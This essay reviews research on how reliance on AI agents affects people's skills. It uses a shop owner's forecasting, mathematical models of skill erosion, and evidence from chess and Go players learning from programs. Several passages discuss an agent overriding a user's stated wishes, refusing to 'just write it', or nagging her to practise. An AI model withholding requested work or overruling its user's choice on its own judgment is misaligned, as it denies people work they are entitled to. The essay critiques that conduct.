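Suppose that after a year the shop owner tells her agent she is happy to forget how to forecast. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, would call this "unlearning" if the skill no longer had any value to her. He draws on Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) introduced the modern idea of deskilling. On Belshaw's reading, Braverman's main concern was who decides that a skill should go. A worker who chooses to give up a task is in a very different position from one whose managers automate it without asking her.

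The simplest rule is that an agent should teach only when the user asks. Her time is her own, and she doesn't have to justify wanting a job done. An accountant who refused to hand over a forecast until his client had tried to make one herself would soon lose the client. The agent also knows little about the rest of her life, such as whether she is caring for a sick parent or planning to sell her shop.

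This rule gives the contented owner what she wants, but it treats every silent owner as if she had consented, including one who would be dismayed to learn that she could no longer forecast. People often misjudge what they are losing. The Turkish students who practised with the chat program didn't realize that they had learned less, and a new owner can't ask for help with occasional bills if she doesn't know that she is forgetting them.

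### Teaching unless told to stop

Alternatively, the agent could teach by default and stop when the user tells it to. People tend to stick with defaults. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically and let them opt out. Far more new employees saved than when they had to sign up. Teaching by default might likewise help people who want to keep a skill but would never get round to asking the agent to teach them.

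Pension saving, however, takes no attention once it has started, while a teaching agent requires some every time. Many more people would probably opt out of the agent's teaching, and those who enjoy thinking hard might be the most likely to stay. An agent that asked users to attempt every email, booking and bill themselves would be unbearable. The default would also reflect an opinion, usually the company's, about which skills matter.

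So having users do some of the work by default makes the most sense for a few skills, mainly those they need to catch the agent's serious mistakes. For a shop owner, forecasting might qualify, but matching payments to invoices probably wouldn't.

The contented owner would have to say no once, which is a small burden if the agent then obeys. The burden would be large if the agent raised the subject every month or made her argue for her forecast. Hou and colleagues' tutor doesn't let learners skip ahead by telling it to "just write it". That is reasonable in a course someone has signed up for, but a personal agent that did the same would put its designer's wishes above those of the person it works for.

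The agent could also have no default and ask the user at the start which skills she wants to keep, as the shop owner's agent did. This avoids guessing, but a new user may not understand the choice well, and she will probably answer in ten seconds and forget about it. Asking again after a few months, when the agent can show her what she has and hasn't been doing, would give her a better basis for deciding.

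### What she would want on reflection

A third view is that the agent should be guided by what its user would endorse on reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, applies this test to reliance. Claude may let people rely on it if they would endorse doing so on reflection, but should not encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Anthropic's example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case changes if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

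In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents human agency as one of five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the revision added a default on supporting it. A strict reading of this seems to favor building people's skills. But an agent that makes good forecasts also gives its owner more choices, even while her own ability declines.

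OpenAI's new Model Spec is more explicit about who decides. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI says that a model should consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked. The model may point out, for example, that she could regret sending an angry email, or that the harder choice better serves her deeper commitments. But it must not treat its prediction of what she will conclude as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. He adds that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, and that its guidelines are weaker still. So a user who doesn't want to be taught could presumably tell the agent so, and it would comply.

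The contented owner shows why this restraint matters. Suppose the agent predicts that she will regret losing the skill. If it acts on that prediction without showing her the forecast, she can't argue with it, because it will treat any objection as the opinion of the unreflective self it has decided to overrule. A company could use the same reasoning to serve its own interests by deciding that people would, on reflection, be glad to depend on its product.

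The prediction is more useful as a reason to tell her something she may not know. The agent could point out that she caught two of its mistakes last year, that she would be less likely to catch them after a year without practice, and that a quarterly forecast would take her about 20 minutes. Belshaw cites Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Such a skill can seem worthless until someone needs it. If the owner knows this and is still content, she has reflected, and the agent should make the forecasts.

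A harder case is the person who never decides whether to build the skill. Each month she asks for a finished forecast because she is busy. She would endorse each request but might not endorse the result after three years. No single request gives the agent a reason to interrupt, so it has to look at the pattern of requests. A short note once or twice a year seems about right, and more would be nagging, but that is an untested judgment.

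### When other people depend on the skill

The shop owner mostly risks her own money, but a doctor who can no longer spot growths without software puts patients at risk without their consent. Even if she is happy to rely on the software and has thought it through, that doesn't settle whether she should. Pilots who lose their skills also put other people at risk, which is why American regulators already encourage them to practise flying by hand.

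Ma and colleagues' respondents mostly wanted the instructor to set the limits and the learner to choose within them, an arrangement that may also work in hospitals. A hospital could decide how much unaided practice its doctors need and let each doctor choose when to do it and which further skills to work on. The hospital would also have to give them time to practise. Otherwise, doctors would reasonably resent an agent that asked them to practise when they were tired at the end of a shift.

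## What happens to skills over years of using an improving AI?

Nobody knows yet, because no experiment has followed people for years while their AI improved. Researchers have used mathematical models instead. In most of these, people who leave nearly all of a task to an AI lose much of their skill at it, a better AI gives them less reason to keep the skill, and the loss can be hard to undo. Modest, regular practice might prevent much of the loss, but only if people forget much more slowly than they learn.

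### Practice against forgetting

A toy model with invented numbers shows how practice and forgetting work against each other. Suppose the shop owner's forecasting skill, *s*, can lie anywhere between 0 and a ceiling *K* of 100. She does a share *p* of the forecasting alone and her agent does the rest. Each month, her skill changes by

*a*·*p*·(*K* − *s*) − *d*·(1 − *p*)·*s*

The first part is learning, which grows with the share she does herself and with how much she still has to learn. The second part is forgetting, which grows with the share she hands over and with how much skill she has to lose. Let *a* be 0.2 and *d* be 0.05. If her skill is 60 and she does 30 percent of the work, she gains 2.4 points in a month and loses 2.1. Her skill settles where the two parts are equal:

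*s* = *a*·*p*·*K* / (*a*·*p* + *d*·(1 − *p*))

| Share she does alone | Long-run skill | Long-run skill if *d* is also 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 31 | 10 |
| 30% | 63 | 30 |
| 50% | 80 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

In the middle column, the first tenth of the work adds 31 points, while the second half adds only 20. This suggests that a little regular practice has a large effect, but the result depends on the assumption that learning is four times as fast as forgetting. If the two are equally fast, as in the last column, her skill is proportional to her practice. In the simulation in *The enrichment paradox*, by contrast, each equal increase in practice adds more than the one before.

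The decline is also slow. If the owner has been doing half the work and cuts her share to a tenth, her skill falls from 80 to 71 after three months, to 53 after a year, and eventually to 31. A three-month trial would measure less than a fifth of the total loss.

An agent that builds skill could raise *p* by leaving her some of the estimates. It could also raise *a* by helping her learn more from each attempt, or lower *d* by keeping her thinking about the parts the agent does. If she does a tenth of the work, either doubling *a* or halving *d* would raise her long-run skill from 31 to 47.

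### When the AI fails less often

The toy model ignores how good the AI is. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask how much skill a firm should preserve in a worker who is less productive than its AI. The firm needs the worker when the AI fails, but involving the worker at other times lowers output. It chooses an engagement level *h*, from 0 (the AI does everything it can) to 1 (the worker stays fully involved). The AI fails with probability *π*, its output when it works is *α*, and the worker's skill on the same scale is *s*. In each period the worker's skill changes in two ways:

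- learning adds *φ*·*h*·*π*·(1 − *π*)·(*α* − *s*)
- erosion takes away *γ*·(1 − *h*)·(1 − *π*)·(*α* − *s*)

Here *φ* sets the speed of learning and *γ* sets the speed of erosion. The product *π*(1 − *π*) is largest when the AI fails half the time. The reasoning is that a worker learns little from an AI that never works and gets no practice at taking over from one that never fails.

Learning and erosion balance when *h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*). The second column of the table below uses values from the paper's illustrations, *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3. The third column adds an invented agent that creates practice whether or not it fails, by asking for the worker's own attempt. That column assumes this practice teaches as much as failures do at their most instructive.

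| How often the AI fails | Engagement needed to keep skill steady | The same, with an agent that creates practice |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 55% | 38% |
| 1 time in 10 | 86% | 61% |
| 1 time in 100 | 98% | 70% |

When an AI becomes more reliable, the worker has to step in less often, so the firm has less reason to preserve the worker's skill and the worker gets fewer chances to practise it. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. A skill-building agent can't make the skill more necessary, but it can let the worker practise without waiting for the AI to fail.

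A firm in this model wants its workers to be only skilled enough to serve as a useful fallback. In one of the paper's examples, the best skill level is about half the AI's. The firm involves its least skilled workers most, because they gain the most from each hour, and lets the skills of anyone above the target decline. The target doesn't depend on how capable the AI will be when it works, because workers' skills will matter only when the AI is down.

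The result changes if workers can leave. Singh and colleagues assume that rival firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so a firm can attract people by offering work that teaches them more. It may then do best to involve its most skilled workers. But workers take their skill with them when they leave. In one example, a firm that trains nobody earns 7.73 per worker, while the rival whose trained staff it later shares earns 7.47. The owner of a personal agent keeps whatever she learns, so she has a better reason to pay for teaching than an employer does.

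Some of this model's assumptions are odd. Workers lose skill in proportion to how far they are behind the AI, so the weakest lose the most, whereas in the toy model the most skilled lose the most. A worker who is better than the AI loses no skill. This model also has only two periods, and in the second a firm whose staff can't leave has no reason to teach anyone.

### Why people may not go back

The toy model also keeps the owner's share of the work constant. In practice she would probably do less as her forecasts fell behind the agent's, which would make them fall further behind. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models this loop across a whole population. Each person works either alone or with AI. Their skill rises towards 1 while they work alone and falls towards a floor while they use AI. The benefit of working alone depends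 on skill. Working with AI gives a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows as more people use it, because their work becomes less original. Each person occasionally compares results with someone else and tends to copy whoever is doing better.

In the simplest version, most people work alone until the AI's benefit rises to about 0.92, when nearly everyone switches to using it. If the benefit then falls, they don't switch back until it drops to about 0.33, because they have lost the skill that would make working alone worthwhile. This dependence on past as well as present conditions is called hysteresis. For example, if two populations have the same AI with a benefit of 0.6, nearly everyone in one could be using it while most people in the other work alone, because the first population once had a higher benefit.

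That version uses an average skill level for everyone. When Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill instead, and skills change about as fast as habits do, the two switching points move much closer together, to 0.79 and 0.96. People who still work alone stay skilled, so others can see the benefit. But if people keep the same habits for a long time, the population splits into experts and people who depend on AI. If they change habits often, nearly everyone ends up with middling skill, and it becomes harder for the population to go back to working alone.

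Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models the speed of forgetting separately from the speed of relearning. He drops the penalty for unoriginal work, so a population of experts adopts AI only when its benefit exceeds 1, the value of expert work. A population that has lost its skill stops using AI only if one person who goes back to working without it regains enough skill, before giving up, to look worth copying. This happens when the benefit of AI is below 0.32 in his standard case, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed of forgetting doesn't change either threshold, but it affects how easily a population becomes dependent on AI when the benefit is between them. At a benefit of 0.6, the tipping point is 71 percent of people using AI when skills fade slowly, and 48 percent when they fade four times as fast.

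The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70 percent used AI and average skill was 0.6. According to the dividing line he fitted to the results, a population returns to working alone if all its non-users and 43 percent of its AI users are skilled, but everyone ends up using AI if half of its non-users and 64 percent of its AI users are skilled. Average skill is the same in both cases. Skill held by a non-user counts about three times as much as skill held by an AI user, because non-users are still practising and others can see the results. A company whose best people are the keenest users of AI could be in the second position without noticing if it measures only average skill.

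An AI rarely gets worse, but it can become more expensive, which may lead people to go back to working alone. In another simulation, Lambiotte doubled the AI's benefit for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to its original level. When the increase lasted 15 time steps, everyone eventually went back to working mostly alone, but when it lasted 17, none of the populations did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the shift to using AI becomes lasting after about four months of increased benefit.

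The two models differ on how much a skill-building agent would help. In Lambiotte's model, an agent that only slows forgetting lengthens the time before a temporary advantage becomes permanent, but it leaves the thresholds unchanged because people who use it for long enough still lose all their skill. Training for people who want to return should help more, since it speeds up relearning. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, an agent that keeps users practising raises the floor to which their skill sinks, and a high enough floor removes the hysteresis altogether. By their formula, the floor needed is about 47 percent of full skill if skills change as fast as habits, and 73 percent if habits change much faster. Using the toy model's generous numbers, users would have to do a little under a fifth of the work alone in the first case and about two-fifths in the second.

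Both models assume that the quality of AI-assisted work doesn't depend on the user's skill. If skill does improve that work, for example by helping the user catch the agent's mistakes, she has a reason to keep it even while using AI. When Lambiotte tested a moderate version of this effect, the range of benefits over which history mattered shrank from 0.24 to 0.05.

### When better help lowers output

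Losing skill might not matter if the AI more than made up for it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes conditions under which the AI doesn't. In the paper's model, people put in effort until more isn't worth the trouble, and better AI lets them stop sooner. If skill never changed, better AI would never lower output. But people also learn through effort, so stopping sooner can reduce their skill enough to lower output.

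In an invented example, a person's output is roughly the sum of their skill, their effort and the AI's help, and more effort is worthwhile only until that sum reaches 50. Novices have a skill of 0 and skilled people have a skill of 40. Each year, a novice has a 1 percent chance of becoming skilled, plus 1 percentage point for each point of effort. A skilled person has a 50 percent chance each year of becoming a novice again.

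| AI's help | Novice's effort | Share who are skilled in the long run | Novice's output | Skilled person's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 38% | 50 | 60 | 54 |
| 30 | 20 | 30% | 50 | 70 | 56 |
| 40 | 10 | 18% | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| 50 | 0 | 2% | 50 | 90 | 51 |
| 60 | 0 | 2% | 60 | 100 | 61 |

Better AI never makes any one person less productive, but as AI quality rises from 30 to 50, so few people are skilled that average output falls. Once novices have stopped trying altogether, their effort can't fall any further, so output rises again as AI improves. A company that tested the better AI for a week would see the gain in productivity but not the loss of skill.

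Aouad and colleagues prove that such a dip appears when skill fades fast enough and the AI reduces people's learning by a larger proportion than it raises the advantage of being skilled. They expect the dip for advanced or newly learned skills, which fade quickly, and think it unlikely for basic ones. The dip ends, so an AI that kept improving could eventually produce more with unskilled users than a weaker one did with skilled users.

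A better agent can also lower output without affecting learning, by giving the user less reason to do her own work. Suppose the shop owner must decide whether to make her own forecast before she knows if the agent's is right, and she values the effort of making it at 30 percent of what a correct forecast is worth. If the agent is right 69 percent of the time, she does the work and always has a correct forecast. If it improves to 71 percent, she stops, and her forecast is right only 71 percent of the time. She is slightly better off by her own reckoning because she saves the effort, but anyone who relies on the forecast, such as her bank, is worse off.

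People who can tell when the AI has failed work hard when it does, which keeps them in practice, while people who can't tell may never make the effort. Aouad and colleagues show that this difference can split a population into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

In this model, a skill-building agent would work by keeping users' effort up. If it got novices to contribute 10 points of effort however good it became, the share of skilled people in the example would stay at 18 percent or more. The paper suggests similar measures, such as making users answer questions before they see a result, and mentions ChatGPT's study mode. The dip can occur even when people take their future skill into account, so warning them about it might not be enough.

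### Why learn what the AI already knows?

*Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) models the decision whether to learn at all. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. The AI can attempt every problem up to difficulty *d* and gets each right with probability *p*. A student who learns up to level *a* can solve every problem up to *a*. The student's payoff is the number of problems the student and the AI can solve between them, minus the cost of learning.

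For a student below the AI's level, learning to solve one more problem helps only when the AI would have got it wrong, so it is worth 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is right. Above the AI's level, it is worth 1. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, learning is worth ten times as much above its level as below it, but a student has to learn everything below that level first.

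As a result, nobody stops learning near the AI's level. In this invented example, learning gets steadily harder, and a person with aptitude *t* (from 0 to 1) would learn up to level *t* without AI.

| What the AI can do | Aptitude needed to go beyond it | Level reached just below that aptitude | Level reached just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50% of problems, right half the time | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
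| Easiest 50%, right 90% of the time | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Easiest 60%, right 90% of the time | Nobody has enough | 0.10 at most | – |

In the second row, two people of nearly equal talent end up with very different abilities. In the last row, the AI is only slightly better, yet even the most talented person no longer finds it worthwhile to surpass the AI.

An agent that teaches well makes learning take less effort. Halving that effort in the second row would halve the aptitude needed to go beyond the AI, to 0.45. But people below that level would still learn very little, because making learning easier doesn't give them a reason to learn. Once an AI can attempt every problem, everyone is below that level, and the only reward left for learning in this model comes from the cases the AI gets wrong.

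That reward may be larger than it looks, because Gao counts every problem equally, whereas one missed tax bill could cost the shop more than fifty correct forecasts save. His students can make up for the AI's error only if they can solve the problem themselves, but the owner might learn a quick check, such as comparing the agent's bills with last year's, which is much easier than learning to forecast.

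People may also learn too little because they think the AI is more accurate than it is. Gao shows that a teacher can correct for this by banning AI from some assignments. If students believe the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the true figure is 60 percent, a quarter of the marks should come from work done without it. A personal agent can't set marks, but it can show its user how often it has been wrong.

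### How far anyone has tested the models

None of these five papers fits its model to records of how people's skills changed over years. Lambiotte says he has not calibrated his model against data, and Gao lists doing so as an open task. The best-supported assumption is that people make less effort when an AI will do the work, and often learn less as a result. Randomized trials have found this over minutes and hours, but the models extend it over years.

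There is less evidence about how fast skills fade. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research implying that unpractised cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months. The toy model's forgetting rate gives a half-life of about 14 months. With a half-life of three months and the same speed of learning, the shop owner's skill would be 9 instead of 31 if she did a tenth of the forecasts alone, and 46 instead of 80 if she did half. If skills fade that fast, an occasional unaided forecast would help her much less than the first table suggests. People may relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, but the models mostly assume that relearning is as slow as learning. A single number for skill is also too simple, since pilots seem to have kept their hand-flying better than their judgment.

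The models also only roughly represent an AI that keeps improving. Frigerio and colleagues hold its abilities fixed, Singh and colleagues let it improve once, and Lambiotte raises its benefit at a steady rate and then stops. Real AI systems have improved much faster than people could adjust, so users may never reach the settled state that most of these results describe.

In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the gap in unaided skill between people who work alone and people who use AI depends on how widely skill varies across the whole group. Suppose half of a company's staff use AI, those who rely on it eventually lose all of the skill, and scores on an unaided test from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average scores of the two halves should then differ by 0.36. A company whose staff had settled into their habits could test this in an afternoon, but finding a gap of that size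 wouldn't prove that AI had caused it. That would require testing the same people again a year or two later.

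## Can people learn from an AI that is better than any human?

People can learn from an AI that is better than any human, at least in board games, where the evidence goes back furthest. Professional Go players made better moves after strong programs became freely available, and four of the world's best chess players seem to have learned ideas that researchers extracted from a chess program. But the gains have often been small among the very best players, and this kind of learning is unusually easy in games.

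### Extracting ideas from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it may have found ideas that no human player has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such ideas and teach them to people. AlphaZero can't explain its moves. It combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search that tries out possible continuations. The researchers looked for ideas inside the network in five steps:

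1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. These positions probably called for ideas that the program had learned late in its training.
2. From each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and several that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity at each move. This activity is a long list of numbers, *z*.
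3. They searched for a list of weights, *v*, that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected ones at every move, so that *v*·*z*(chosen) ≥ *v*·*z*(rejected). With invented lists of three numbers, the weights (0, 1, 0) score a chosen position of (2, 5, 1) as 5 and a rejected one of (3, 1, 1) as 1. The researchers took the list with the smallest total weight, which sets most weights to zero, and treated it as a candidate idea.
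4. They checked that another program could learn the idea. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the idea, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This requirement removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
5. They checked that the idea was new to people, by testing whether they could rebuild its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

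Of every 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would survive both checks.

Four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving ideas. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no description of the ideas behind them. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

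| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

One idea the grandmasters seem to have learned is to provoke a small weakness that matters only much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly exposed Black's king. As a result, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster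 solved none of the first four puzzles on this idea and two of the four new ones.

The study is small, and its researchers call it a proof of concept. Learning isn't the only possible explanation for the results. Some puzzles may have been harder than others, and Schut and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero's answers may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The study had no comparison group that solved the puzzles without seeing the answers, and it didn't test the players again later. A move counted as correct only if it was the one AlphaZero preferred. This may sometimes have understated what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

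As with the better AI tutors, the players made their own attempt before they saw an answer. But they got examples without explanations, which probably suits only people who already know a great deal. Schut and colleagues expect other learners to need other methods. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies, which would be closer to Socratic tutoring.

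### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which two players surround territory with stones. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was in a place that players learn from childhood to avoid. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move.

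Players soon began to study such moves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says top players now study the program's sequences and treat them as normal. He helped build the program, so he isn't a neutral witness, but measurements of the games support his account.

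A 2023 study by Shin and others found that human Go moves became better and more novel after superhuman AI appeared. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes the increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021 as remarkable.

The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarizes research by Choi and others, who found that move quality hardly changed until a free program built on the new methods appeared in 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained much more than older ones.

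Better evidence comes from a study, described by Bilalić and colleagues, of Go players doing military service in South Korea without access to the new software. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may also have disrupted practice in other ways, but this is the closest thing to an experiment that Go offers.

### More complicated games, and more mistakes

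Professionals also seem to have changed the kind of game they play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional tournament games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period, to find out how entangled the board was after each move.

To measure this, they used KataGo, a strong open-source program, to predict who would end up controlling each point on the board. They then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the prediction changed for every group of stones and every disputed area. They treated two of these as linked if their predictions shifted together, and as more strongly linked if they were close to each other. A single number summarizes all the links, and when it is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

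This number was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then levelled off well above its old level. General improvement can't explain the rise, because among amateurs the number falls as players get better. Beginners score even higher than random play, since they fight over every stone at close range. Modern professionals keep several distant parts of the board unsettled at once, as the strongest programs do.

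Cerioli and colleagues credit AI with this change, and point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around 2008. But in the first few years, professionals are unlikely to have learned a new style from a program they could easily beat. Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone's Elo rating at about 2,000, while the best human player's was almost 4,000. Something else probably started the trend, and it may have contributed to the later rise as well.

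Players can play more complicated games without handling them well, so Cerioli and colleagues counted errors, meaning moves that KataGo rated at least three points worse than the best available. They looked only at games that were still close, because programs give up points they don't need when winning comfortably and, when losing badly, play on where a person would resign.

In close games since 2016, professionals made errors on 4.4 percent of moves and programs on 2.1 percent. The professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5 and 10 percent in the middle of the game and approached 15 percent near the end, while the programs' rate stayed low. Tiredness, shortage of time and accumulating fights may all contribute to this. KataGo's evaluations may also favour programs that resemble it. The comparison doesn't include professionals before 2016,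 so we can't tell from it whether they handle complicated positions better than they used to.

Some of the remaining difference may be impossible to teach. Schut and colleagues note that people can learn a program's ideas but can't acquire its computing power. For example, a player who knows it is good to leave three fights unsettled still has to keep track of all three.

### Chess players and their computers

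Bilalić and colleagues describe research by Gaessler and Piezunka on chess in the 1980s, when West German players could buy chess computers and Soviet players generally couldn't. The West Germans improved more, but the computers helped only players who were weaker than the machine.

By the mid-2000s, the best commercial chess programs played better than any human. To look for the effect on human play, Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of Stockfish, a modern program that would lose to the world's best player about once in 1,000 games. The moves came from each year's top 20 players in the world, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65.

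The best chess players improved slowly over the whole period, but the best young players improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The record for the youngest grandmaster also fell quickly in those years. Bobby Fischer set it in 1958 at 15 and a half, and by 2002 it was 12 years and 7 months. Nobody can say how much of this came from chess programs and how much from easier access to games and opponents online.

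The neural-network programs that followed AlphaZero had no visible effect on the best chess players' accuracy, which fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and playing from home during the pandemic. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. He went 125 games without losing between 2018 and 2020, yet his moves were slightly less accurate than at his peak in the early 2010s. Accuracy may be an incomplete measure of skill, because a player who steers games into positions that opponents find difficult can win more often without matching Stockfish's moves more closely.

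Chess and Go players were also in different positions when the new programs arrived. Chess programs were already far ahead of people, and the new methods added fewer than 30 Elo points. The best Go program's rating rose from about 2,000 to over 5,000, so players suddenly had much more to learn from it. How much people gain seems to depend on how much the AI can show them that they haven't already had a chance to learn.

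### Better, but more alike

People who learn from the same teacher may start to play the same way. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that Go players' choices have matched those of a strong program much more often since such programs became public in 2017. Cerioli and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Choi and others that found play had converged on fewer patterns. They also cite Beheim's finding that professionals' openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then settled down.

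This doesn't contradict the increase in novelty. A move can be new to Go and, within a year, be what everybody plays.

Players may not mind, since the shared moves are better, but they may also share the program's mistakes. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead programs like KataGo. A Go player who makes the same mistake loses only a game. But if ten shop owners learn to forecast from the same agent, and it overestimates December sales, all ten will order too much stock.

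### What made this learning possible

Go and chess players had three advantages. A program could rate each move immediately and very precisely. They could practise as much as they liked at almost no cost. They badly wanted to improve, because their careers depended on it.

A fourth advantage is that tournament rules ban computer help during a game. Players study with the program, but every tournament tests how well they play without it, and no one has to persuade them to practise.

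Few other kinds of work have all four. The table gives a rough judgement for three of them.

| | Chess and Go | Law | Medicine | The shop's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score for each decision | Yes | Rarely: a court rules on the whole case, often months later | Sometimes: a laboratory can confirm what a growth was | Yes, at the end of the month, but luck affects it |
| Cheap practice | Unlimited | Invented cases, with no exact score | Stored scans with known diagnoses; much harder for treatment | Past months and invented shops |
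| Wish to improve | Strong | Strong in trainees, variable later | Strong in trainees, variable later | Variable |
| Regular work without AI | Every tournament game | Some examinations and hearings | Some examinations, and little afterwards | Only if the agent steps aside |

Chess's exact score is probably the hardest thing to replace in other fields. People trust a chess program's judgement of a move because the program beats everyone. A legal AI may rate one argument above another, but it has no comparable record of winning, and nobody can replay the trial with the other argument. If only the AI evaluates a young lawyer's arguments, the lawyer may just learn to agree with it. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea works in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

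Parts of medicine come closer to Go. A doctor could search a recorded colonoscopy for growths, then see what the software found and then the laboratory's results, much as a Go player reviews a finished game with a program. By contrast, the Polish doctors whose detection rate fell had software marking possible growths on the screen while they worked.

The shop owner makes only twelve forecasts a year, which is too few to learn quickly. Her agent could use her bank records to take her back to a month two years ago, show her only what she knew then, ask for a forecast and reveal the real balance a minute later. She could make 24 scored forecasts over a few evenings, although she might remember some of the outcomes. The agent could also use invented shops, as long as their customers paid as unpredictably as real ones. She might not choose to spend her evenings this way, though, because she isn't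 in a tournament that requires her to forecast.

### Proofs that outrun their readers

Mathematicians can test a proof exactly by writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But a proof that passes doesn't necessarily teach anyone why the result is true.

Suppose an AI wrote a correct proof that was 17 million lines long. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about eight years to read it. A version cut to 76,000 lines would take about 13 days, but reading it would not guarantee understanding it. Lean can check that each line follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't identify the few ideas that make the proof work, which are what another mathematician would want to learn.

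Once an AI has finished a proof, people can look for the ideas in it by simplifying it and explaining it in ordinary mathematical language. This is a demanding way to learn from a superior AI, but others can learn from the result too.

Authors can publish a proof without understanding it. One remedy is for a conference to ask for a video of an author explaining the work.

This resembles the explanation gate that seemed to help novice programmers, but the gate could ask follow-up questions and reject a weak answer. In a video, an author could read out a script that an AI wrote, and viewers can't ask questions.

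Employers can go further by questioning job candidates about their papers in person. Like a Go player at a tournament, a candidate who has to answer questions about a proof without AI has a reason to study beforehand.

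## Can learning narrow the gap between people and AI, or only slow its growth?

Learning can narrow the gap between people's unaided performance and AI's on tasks that have a best possible result, such as an accurate cash forecast. Across software and research work, where AI improves fastest, learning can at most slow the gap's growth. The gap between the skill needed to supervise an AI and the skill its user has may behave differently, as may the gap between people who learn from AI and people who don't.

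### The arithmetic of unaided performance

METR, a non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster.

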